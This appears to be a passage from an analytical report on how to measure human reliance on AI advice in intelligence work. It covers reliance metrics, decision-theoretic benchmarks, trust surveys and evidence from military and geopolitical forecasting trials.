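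The team is therefore 13.5 points, or 27 cases, below the best possible choice. In 15 of those cases, the analyst kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one, so under-reliance accounts for 7.5 points of the gap. In the other 12, the analyst gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, so over-reliance accounts for the remaining 6 points.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn such counts into two rates:

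**Relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ cases where only the AI was right = 35 ÷ 50 = 70%**

**Relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where only the human was right = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%**

Over-reliance lost the team fewer points than under-reliance, but only because the analysts had fewer chances to over-rely. They handled bad advice much worse than good advice. If an adversary learned to fool the AI, and the cases where only the analyst was right rose from 20 to 40, over-relying at the same rate would lose the team 12 points instead of 6.

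Estimating these rates takes a lot of data. Eight out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Narrowing that range to ten percentage points either way would take more than 90 cases in which only the analyst was right, and therefore more than 900 questions. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing cases so that their AI, normally right 86% of the time, was wrong on half of them.

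### Three different rates of "over-reliance"

Researchers don't agree on what to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found several competing definitions. The same 200 cases could give an over-reliance rate of 80%, 60% or 6%:

- **80%** is the share of the AI's 40 wrong answers after which the final judgement was also wrong (32 cases). This includes 20 cases where the analyst was already wrong and the AI merely confirmed it.
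- **60%** is the share of the analysts' 20 right answers that they gave up for a wrong one (12 cases).
- **6%** is those same 12 cases as a share of all 200.

Anyone comparing two products needs to check that the vendors divided by the same thing.

Eight of the 22 experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure measures whether people were right to agree or switch. The analysts in the example ended up agreeing with the AI in 177 cases and switched in 47 of the 70 where they had first disagreed. Another team could match both figures by switching in 47 of the 50 cases where only the AI was right and never switching wrongly, and it would score 88.5%, compared with the analysts' 76.5%.

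Real records will also contain cases missing from the example. Campagner and colleagues list all eight combinations of a right or wrong first judgement, advice and final judgement. In one, the analyst abandons a right answer that the AI also gave, perhaps because the AI argued for it badly. Counting such cases as under-reliance would hide a different problem, since the analyst had nothing to gain by switching.

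Evaluators should also examine cases where the analyst and the AI make the same mistake, which neither of Schemmer's rates includes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. An evaluator can check for this by comparing how many sources analysts open after seeing an AI conclusion that matches their own and after seeing one that differs.

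### An ideal decision maker with the same information

The 90% benchmark is too demanding, because reaching it requires knowing who was right in each disagreement. When the analysts and the AI disagreed, the AI was right in 50 cases out of 70. An analyst who can't tell which 50 should follow the AI every time, and would score 80%. By Schemmer's measure she would have over-relied at every opportunity, even though she could not have done better with the information she had.

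*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the human-AI team with an ideal decision maker who has the same information. She sees the case file, the human's judgement and the AI's advice. She knows how often the judgement and the advice are each right in cases of that kind, but not which is right this time, so she picks the one with the better expected score.

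Suppose the analysts do have one clue, which is whether the AI cites a report that they can open. The 70 disagreements might divide like this:

| | AI right | Analyst right | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cites a report | 40 | 5 | Follow the AI |
| AI cites nothing | 10 | 15 | Keep own answer |

The ideal decision maker gets 55 of the 70 right. Adding the 110 cases that both partners got right gives 165 of 200, or 82.5%. Working with the analysts could therefore add 2.5 points to the AI's score, rather than the 10 points estimated with hindsight.

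The team's 76.5% is 6 points below this benchmark. To explain the shortfall, Guo and colleagues ask how well the ideal decision maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real analysts did. They followed it in 47 disagreements and she would choose 45, so she must accept two more answers that cite nothing. This costs her an average of 0.4 right answers and lowers her score to 82.3%. The shortfall then has two parts:

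- **Reliance loss**, from following the AI too often or too rarely: 82.5 − 82.3 = 0.2 points
- **Discrimination loss**, from following it in the wrong cases: 82.3 − 76.5 = 5.8 points

The analysts followed about the right amount of advice, but mostly failed to tell good advice from bad. They were right in 43 of the 70 disagreements, and would have been right in about 40 if they had chosen at random which 47 times to follow the AI. Urging them to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would achieve almost nothing, but teaching them to look for a cited report could raise their accuracy by several points.

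Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-analysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People followed it somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

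In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little by adding their judgements to the AI's. This left almost no room for synergy. An evaluator could calculate the possible gain from a small pilot before paying for a full trial.

A third re-analysis bears on whether analysts should judge a case before they see the AI's advice. When people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, those who judged first followed the AI at a better overall rate (a lower reliance loss) but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it (a higher discrimination loss).

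The benchmark is harder to calculate when every case file is a unique set of documents. If the evaluator treats each file as its own category, the ideal decision maker in effect knows every answer, and the benchmark rises back to 90%. Guo and colleagues use that figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and check that the pattern holds on held-back data. The evaluator should also name the clue in advance, because with only 70 disagreements some clue will fit by chance.

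Real analysts often can't know how reliable the AI is on each kind of case, especially if the agency has just changed models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a rational person who knows only that the AI's predictions are related to the truth to at least some minimum degree. It proves that she can guarantee herself an improvement if the AI's errors are not positively correlated with her own. If they are positively correlated, she can be sure of gaining only if the AI is good enough, and her own judgement poor enough, to make up for the correlation.

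Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. So when analysts fall short of the ideal, their agency may be partly at fault if it never gave them the AI's results by type of question.

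### How much the AI adds to what the analyst knows

The same comparison can show whether the advice was worth having. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure what one source of information adds to another:

**Value the AI adds = best score using the analyst's judgement and the AI's advice − best score using the analyst's judgement alone**

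If we ignore the clue about cited reports, the AI adds 15 points in the example (80 − 65). For yes-or-no answers, the analysts' judgements add nothing to the AI's, because the AI is more likely to be right even when an analyst disagrees with it. Their judgements do help to set probabilities, since the AI is right in 85% of the cases where the analyst agrees and 71% of those where she doesn't. Using them would improve the best possible Brier score from 0.160 to 0.156.

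Two equally accurate AIs can help people by different amounts. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI. They disguised two facts about each house, such as the year of remodelling, by relabelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales. Only one of the two AIs used these facts, but the researchers added noise to its data so that both were about equally accurate.

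The AI that used the disguised facts reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, barely more than the 6.0 for the other AI. The gap widened to 6.9 against 5.3 when the screen also highlighted the facts from which the AI had learned something that people tend to miss. An ordinary explanation of the AI's estimate did no better than no explanation. The researchers built the task so that one AI would have something to add, so the experiment shows that the measure can work but not how often real tools would benefit.

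The method can also show how much of the available information people leave unused. Guo and colleagues re-analysed judgements of whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value of the available information, and people's own judgements about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%. People also made too little use of flickering faces, which a trainer could teach them to look for.

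### Some people work better with AI than others

An average reliance rate can hide large differences between analysts. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. In simplified form, their model is:

**Chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

Each question has one difficulty for people working alone and another for people working with an AI. Suppose both difficulties are zero for one question. An analyst with an ability of 1 alone and 1.5 with the AI would have a 73% chance of answering correctly alone and an 82% chance with the AI. A colleague with an ability of 0 alone and 2 with the AI would have a 50% chance alone and an 88% chance with the AI. An agency that chose people for AI-assisted work by their solo results would pick the first analyst, even though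 the colleague would do better with the AI.

The data come from *ChatBench*, a collection of 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. 667 people each answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate an augmentation of 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. The 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points when people used them.

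A model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with the AI, predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so people who did well alone tended to do well with the AI, but with many exceptions. That figure may be too low, because only three questions measure solo ability poorly. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64. Even then, at least 38% of the variation in ability with the AI was unrelated to solo ability.

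The good collaborators seem to have been better at taking account of what information the AI had. Language models rated each person's messages for signs of this, and the ratings predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone. Northeastern University reports that some participants asked the chatbot to "help me answer this question" without including the question, while others explained that they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation fit for a 12-year-old. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't prove cause and effect, since a well-specified message may get a better reply whatever its writer was thinking.

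They also applied their method to the data from Bansal's experiments, where 1,621 people received an AI's advice but could not discuss it with the AI. In those experiments, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. In the chatbot data, people improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. The tasks and the AIs also differed, so conversation may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, reliance rates measured with a tool that displays one answer may not apply to a chatbot.

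Riedl and Weidmann draw these conclusions only about groups, and an agency should not grade an individual analyst on a dozen questions. To find out who needs training, it can give each analyst several dozen questions under each condition. The study's textbook physics problems have little in common with a file of conflicting cables, and both of its chatbots are now old, so the agency should also use its own material.

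### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking analysts whether they trust the tool is much easier than recording what they do with it, but it measures their attitude rather than their reliance, which is behaviour. An analyst may distrust a chatbot and still use its answer because her report is due in ten minutes.

Schemmer and colleagues measured how often people correctly switched to the AI's advice and how often they kept right answers, in an experiment where 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. For half of them, the AI's advice came with highlighted words as an explanation. Explanations raised the share of correct switches from 30% to 39%, a borderline significant difference, and did not significantly change how often people kept right answers. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so a trust survey would not have detected the only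 improvement in reliance.

People can rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, because it was easier to reach and they could ask it things anonymously. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI.

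Citations may also inflate ratings of trust and satisfaction. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer weakly. An analyst who sees several citations may rate the tool highly without opening any of them.

Surveys are still useful for finding out why analysts avoid a tool or what annoys them about it. They are more informative if the evaluator can check the analysts' responses. For example, the evaluator could ask "Out of 100 answers about troop movements, how many would the AI get right?" instead of "Do you trust the AI?" If analysts say 95 and the true figure is 80, the agency can tell them that they overestimate the AI's accuracy on this topic.

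### When the AI doesn't give an answer

All of these measures require the AI to give an answer that the analyst can accept or reject. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a real exchange can end in an answer that neither partner started with, and that some tools offer evidence without any prediction. If a search tool puts the crucial cable on the fourth page of results, the analyst may never see it. Her judgement may then be wrong because of the tool, but her reliance rates are unaffected because she has rejected no advice.

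The evaluator can start with logs, which can record what the analyst asked, which results appeared, which ones she opened and how the text changed between the first draft and the finished report. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that records of conversations show what users say next but not most of their beliefs or later decisions. An analyst may open a source without reading it, or ignore it because she already knows what it says. The evaluator can fill some of these gaps by asking analysts for a probability estimate before the search, after it and after the draft, but should ask only a random subset of them, since the questions may change how they work.

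To measure the AI's influence, the evaluator can vary what it contributes and see how much the final judgement moves:

| What the AI shapes | What to log | What to vary at random | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search | Results displayed and opened | The rank of one important report | Whether analysts use the report, and their final probability |
| The draft | Each version of the text | The probability in the opening judgement | How much of the difference survives |
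| The question | Questions before and after the AI's suggestions | Whether the AI suggests any | How many explanations analysts consider |

Suppose two groups of analysts get the same file on the border, but the AI's draft assessment puts the chance of closure at 40% for one group and 80% for the other. If the groups' finished reports give averages of 54% and 70%, then 16 of the 40 percentage points between the drafts, or 40% of the difference, remain after the analysts' editing. The analysts may still believe that they reached their own conclusions. The evaluator can also put a false statement in the draft and count how often it appears in the finished reports.

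An experiment on search should also examine what analysts infer from the tool's choices. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies AI that selects which information to show a decision maker. The best selection depends on whether people consider why the AI chose that information. An analyst who sees three highlighted cables may conclude that the other 200 don't matter, even though the tool chose those three only because she was likely to miss them. The evaluator can test this by telling half the analysts how the tool selects its highlights.

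Guo and colleagues' measure of added value also works on written reports. They trained image models on 12,228 chest X-rays, with blood test results as the reference answers, and compared the models' predictions with radiologists' free-text reports. For every model, the predictions and the reports each contained useful information that the other lacked. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends this work by training a language model to point out signals in a text that are not reflected in the existing decisions.

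An agency could in principle apply the same procedure to its analysts' finished assessments to find out which parts of the file the analysts overlook. But it would struggle to find enough cases with known outcomes, since even the Canadian study of real intelligence forecasts had only 1,514.

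## What trials with analysts and forecasters have found

Most of the evidence has come from clinics, classrooms and online panels. In a few trials closer to intelligence work, soldiers read news reports, officers planned strikes, people identified aircraft and volunteers forecast world events.

### German soldiers and a gas attack in Syria

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with 29 German soldiers, aged 20 to 33, who were studying for a master's degree in intelligence. The exercise was based on events in Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria, where sarin gas killed at least 86 people on 4 April 2017. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said ordinary bombs had hit a store of poison gas belonging to insurgents.

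Each soldier received the same 50 news articles, some of them in French, Russian, Arabic or Persian. All contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. The researchers randomly assigned 14 soldiers to use an AI tool called deepCOM, which answered typed questions with references, summarised articles, and labelled people, places, organisations and times. The other 15 used the same interface with an ordinary keyword search instead of the AI.

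The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions, citing at least one article for each, and 5 more minutes to judge how likely various statements were. The reference answers came from seven experienced military analysts, who answered the same questions without AI or a time limit.

| Part of the test | With AI | Without AI | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, short factual answers | 3.57 | 2.47 | +45% | 0.002 |
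| Task 3, short factual answers | 3.57 | 2.13 | +67% | under 0.001 |
| Task 4, longer factual answers | 2.14 | 1.40 | +53% | 0.061 |
| Task 6, first part, longer factual answers | 3.21 | 1.40 | +130% | 0.053 |
| Task 2, argument needed | 2.50 | 2.20 | +14% | 0.365 |
| Task 5, argument needed | 1.71 | 1.00 | +71% | 0.219 |
| Task 6, second part, argument needed | 1.50 | 0.87 | +73% | 0.378 |
| **Total** | **18.2** | **11.5** | **+59%** | **0.007** |

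(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect.)

The total is good evidence of augmentation. The gain was about one standard deviation, compared with an average of 0.64 in the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. The estimate is imprecise because so few people took part, and the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points.

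Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the AI mainly helps with questions that have direct, factual answers, but their scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear from the p-values. On two of the three argumentative tasks, the AI group's lead was as large in percentage terms as on the short factual ones. Scores varied so much from person to person that 29 soldiers were too few to distinguish those leads from chance. Both tasks also came late in the test, when many soldiers were running out of time. The other argumentative task, Task 2, came early and had a gain of only 14%, so it is the best evidence for the conclusion.

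Participants had 25 minutes for 21 questions, or 71 seconds for each, including searching, reading and writing. The experts took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The trial therefore measured how much people can find in a hurry, and an analyst with a day to spend might gain much less from AI. The groups with and without AI both finished in 30 minutes because they had the same time limit. Nitzl and colleagues infer that AI can save time by comparing the AI group with the experts, but the group without AI was faster than the experts by the same amount.

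Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the answer was none. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and there were none. The AI search got both wrong because it always returned some passage that looked like an answer. The soldiers may have caught some of these errors, since the AI group outscored the other group on every question but one, and therefore on at least one of the trick questions.

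The soldiers with AI also gave probabilities closer to the experts', differing from them by 0.85 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.04 for the other soldiers. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Probabilities closer to the experts' are not necessarily more accurate, especially for an event that governments still dispute. The AI group was no more confident than the other group, although its answers were better.

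The study had no AI-alone condition, although the researchers could easily have added one by typing the 21 questions into deepCOM. Without it, nobody can tell whether the soldiers improved the tool's answers or made some of them worse. The attack was also world news, so the language model's training data probably included coverage of it. In earlier tests with other settings, the model's summaries had added too much outside information. Requiring a source for each answer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model trained on data containing the answer can find a supporting article more easily.

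One of the four authors worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the article declares no commercial relationship that could be a conflict of interest. An independent team should repeat the trial with several cases, working analysts and a current model, which might well answer "none" to the trick questions.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers spent about two weeks building tools for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in combat. Their job is related to intelligence analysis, but they decide what to do about a target that someone else has usually identified. The published figures often compare something other than human-machine teaming.

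In the first sprint, in April, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then similar scenarios with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). An Air Force colonel reported that the team's average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. He said the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with human ones.

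Everyone used the software second, so the gain in speed includes whatever they learned from the first scenario. Half of them should have started with the software. The figures also describe different conditions, since the time is for the team but the colonel credited the extra solutions to the software. Henley doesn't report the number of participants or a margin of error.

The task in July was to match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools, but most of the results it reports are about the machines. They made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

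No officer can read 300 options per problem in a battle. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and at that rate 90 of the 300 would be unusable. The useful measure would be how often the officer chooses a good option and how long that takes.

For the September experiment, seven development teams built tools that drafted courses of action, such as a route for a bomber and the refuelling and jamming it would need. Some problems were closer to intelligence, such as how to gather information on a strange electromagnetic signal. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48% of those were valid.

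This compares AI alone with humans alone, with no score for people using the tools. One lieutenant described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If officers can fix the rest quickly, the team might do better than either officers or AI alone, but it could also do worse than the best tool if officers change plans that were already sound.

The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people forgot under pressure. The company with the best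 tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them.

Choosing the best of several tools also overstates the AI's performance. Suppose six tools each produce 20 plans, and every tool's true rate of valid plans is 90%. The highest of the six scores will average about 97%. The Air Force would have to test the top-scoring tool again on new problems to estimate its true rate. But luck of this size couldn't explain a 49-point gap, so the best tool probably was better than these participants at these unfamiliar problems.

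### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on reliance in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After answering, most saw a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

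Each participant did this ten times. The researchers randomised whether the adviser was human or AI, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right. They mainly measured how often people switched answers.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with moderate knowledge of AI, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. They suggest that a little knowledge of AI leads people to trust it too much, and that people who learn more come to understand its limits.

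Switching to the AI's answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some of its advice was right. But the advice was, by design, right only about half the time, so on questions with two possible answers it was no more accurate than guessing. The participants couldn't know that, and many had been told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing". They also had little skill at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without time pressure, when guessing would have yielded 2.5. Trained analysts working with an accurate AI would face a very different choice.

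In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds analysed, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex.

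The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in training (4.6%), while the public switched at about the same rate for both. This is encouraging for an agency that plans to give its analysts a tool's test results.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used, and the cadets took it in 2025. Cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the public. The analysis adjusts for that difference, but cadets who volunteered may differ from civilians in many other ways.

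The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which suggests severe under-reliance, but this figure may be misleading. According to the paper, the analysis covered only the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine conditions and a contradiction half the time, there should be about 780 such rounds, but the paper's table has 1,592. For the cadets, there should be about 260, but the table has 516. The extra rounds may include cases where the AI agreed with a correct first answer, so the person had no advice to reject.

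### How professionals take advice

Stephen Hood, a researcher at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American government, studied how the presentation of advice affects people. In *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), participants counted particular features in an image or a text, tasks he chose because they resemble analysts' work. A simulated AI offered its own count. The simple version showed only the preferred result from six algorithms, while the fuller version showed all six with measures of how well each fitted the data.

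Experienced professionals were more accurate with the fuller version, and also when they could choose between the two versions, whichever they chose. They reported relying more on the AI when they saw the fuller version, but their answers showed that they didn't. This is another reason to record what analysts do with advice instead of asking them about it.

In a separate experiment, members of the public looked at film posters and decided whether to produce the films, as a stand-in for analysts deciding whether to accept an AI-recommended product. The AI gave its recommendations in words or as percentages. People who considered themselves non-experts accepted more of its recommendations when the format differed from the one they had practised with. Redesigning a tool's screen could therefore change how much an agency's newer analysts rely on it, even if the model stays the same.

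### IARPA's hybrid forecasting tournament

IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition used by far the most real-world questions of these trials. It tested whether people and statistical models together could forecast world events better than people alone. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 1,085 people, recruited online, who made forecasts on 398 questions between April and November 2019. The questions covered subjects such as elections, battle deaths, disease and the price of petrol in Nairobi. Participants earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, with prizes for accuracy.

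The trial had four groups:

| What the group saw | People | Average score | Score at the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither charts nor machine forecasts | 538 | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Charts of past data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Charts and a machine forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable machine forecasts | 199 | 0.002 | −0.508 |

The researchers rescaled these Brier scores so that each question has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better. The second and third groups give the best test of how a machine forecast affects individuals, because they used the same platform and differed only in whether they saw the forecast. Those who saw it scored only 0.012 better on average. The difference may be this small partly because machine forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions. The first group had the best average score, but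 it used a different website run by another organisation.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. This conclusion seems to rest on the best quarter of scores, where the group with a machine forecast leads. But that group's scores were the most spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.14 compared with 0.96 in the first group. A tool that only made people bolder would also improve the best scores and worsen the worst. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by measuring forecasters' skill on earlier questions, before anyone sees the tool.

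The programme's main result came from SAGE, the researchers' system for merging human and machine forecasts into one probability. SAGE gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It gave a machine forecast as much weight as the forecasts of eight average people on questions with a suitable series of past data, and as much as those of four on other questions. The best official version of SAGE scored about 10% better than the best combination of forecasts from the first group, with 0.3065 against 0.3398 on a form of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2.

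Very little of it came from adding the machines at the end. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the score in stages to explain the gap of 0.0333 between the two official versions:

- A better formula for combining the first group's forecasts accounts for about 31% of the gap.
- Adding the forecasts of people on the SAGE platform, most of whom had charts or models to look at, brings the total to 97%.
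- Mixing in the machine forecasts supplies the last 3%.

The middle step also raises the number of forecasters from 538 to 1,085. Larger crowds tend to be more accurate because more individual errors cancel out, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing a machine forecast from the benefit of having more people. A fairer test would have combined equal numbers from each group.

The AI of 2019 was also very limited. Most participants saw a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series of numbers from its past values. The other models worked poorly or covered few questions, and participants rarely used the controls for adjusting them. People were needed for the many questions without a suitable data series, whereas a language model can attempt all 398 questions.

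### Forecasting with a language model

People seem to forecast better with a language model's help. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident.

The study did not isolate the reason for the gain. The assistant may have supplied useful facts, or talking to it may have made people think for longer. Or people may have noticed that its forecasts were overconfident and corrected for it. An agency could test this by giving one group only the AI's probability, a second only the facts it has gathered, and a third both. If the facts alone produce the whole gain, the agency could hide the probability and reduce the risk that analysts simply adopt it.

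Meanwhile, AI forecasters working alone have improved quickly:

- In tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2024 and 2025, AI systems got steadily better but stayed behind the site's professional forecasters, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) describes the experts' lead as significant.
- In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a widely used test.
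- By October 2026, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) could cite work by the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation, as showing that AI had been doing better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events.

Comparing only assisted and unassisted forecasters was a reasonable shortcut when experts were clearly ahead of the machines, but it no longer is.

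What analysts have that public forecasters lack is secret information, so an evaluator should score questions with and without it separately. Here are some invented Brier scores:

| Questions | Share | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 70% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Some secret reports | 30% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| **All** | | **0.144** | **0.134** |

The team does better overall, but the agency would do better still (0.12) if the AI answered the first kind of question and the team answered the second. If the AI can run on the agency's secure network, the evaluator should also give it the secret reports. The team's lead on the second kind of question might then disappear.

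A tool that improves each analyst's forecasts can also make the whole office's forecast worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* warns that many people may privately consult the same AI and then make similar errors. If *n* analysts have equal average squared errors *e* (measured against the best possible forecast), no shared tendency to guess too high or too low, and errors with correlation *ρ*, then:

**Squared error of their average forecast = e × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]**

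Suppose ten analysts working without AI each have an error of 0.04, and the correlation between their errors is 0.1. The error of their average is 0.0076. With the AI, each analyst's error falls to 0.03, but the correlation rises to 0.5. The error of their average is now 0.0165, more than twice as high, even though every analyst has improved.

These numbers are invented, and the effect could be much smaller in practice. An agency can measure it by averaging the forecasts within each group of its trial and scoring those averages as well as the individual forecasts. If the correlation is high, the agency could give analysts different parts of the evidence, which according to the survey avoids herding among AI forecasters. It could also collect everyone's forecast before anyone opens the chatbot.

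### How close the trials come

The table compares the main trials with what an agency would want. "Known answers" means the researchers could score responses against facts or events rather than opinions.

| Trial | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Working intelligence analysts | Known answers | Enough cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitzl and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No, soldiers studying intelligence | Partly, experts' answers | No, one event and 29 people |
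| DASH, April | Yes | Partly | Yes | No, battle managers | Partly, judged validity | Numbers not given |
| DASH, September | Yes | Yes | No | No, military operators | Partly, judged validity | Numbers not given |
| Horowitz and Kahn | First answers only | No, advice random | Yes | No, general public | Yes | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | First answers only | No, advice random | Yes | No, cadets | Yes | For large differences |
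| Benjamin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, paid online volunteers | Yes | Yes, 398 questions |

Only the forecasting tournament combined all three conditions with known answers and plenty of cases, but its machines were simple statistical models and its forecasters were not analysts. None of the six trials tested working intelligence analysts with a modern language model. In the German trial, the participants closest to working analysts were the seven experts, who worked without the AI.

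The German result justifies trying a search and summary tool on urgent factual work, but it gives no reason to expect better judgements about what a foreign government intends. No trial in the table shows that analysts would improve on a current model's own answers. The best way for an agency to test whether they would is to copy the tournament's design, with analysts in place of the volunteers and a current model in place of ARIMA. IARPA could also use this design in REASON, its programme for tools that improve analysts' reports, by having independent graders score reports from the analyst alone, the AI alone and the two together.

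## Checking decisions after the tool is in use

Suppose analysts in an agency's trial work through 300 test cases with the AI and make no severe errors. The true rate of severe errors could still be about 1%.

Statisticians call the calculation behind this figure the rule of three. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* equals 3/*n*. After *n* cases without an error, the agency can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/*n*, or 1% for the 300 cases here. If it makes 20,000 judgements a year with the tool, it could face up to 200 severe errors a year.

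Showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 cases without an error. A single error in 300 cases raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. These figures assume that future cases will resemble the test cases, so 300 cases from a quiet spring are weak evidence about how the team will perform during a war in autumn.

Everyday use provides many more cases than testing, but usually nobody checks whether the decisions were right. If reviewers notice only half of the severe errors and find none in *n* uses, they can be 95% confident that the severe error rate is below about 6/*n*, instead of the 3/*n* they could claim if they noticed every error.

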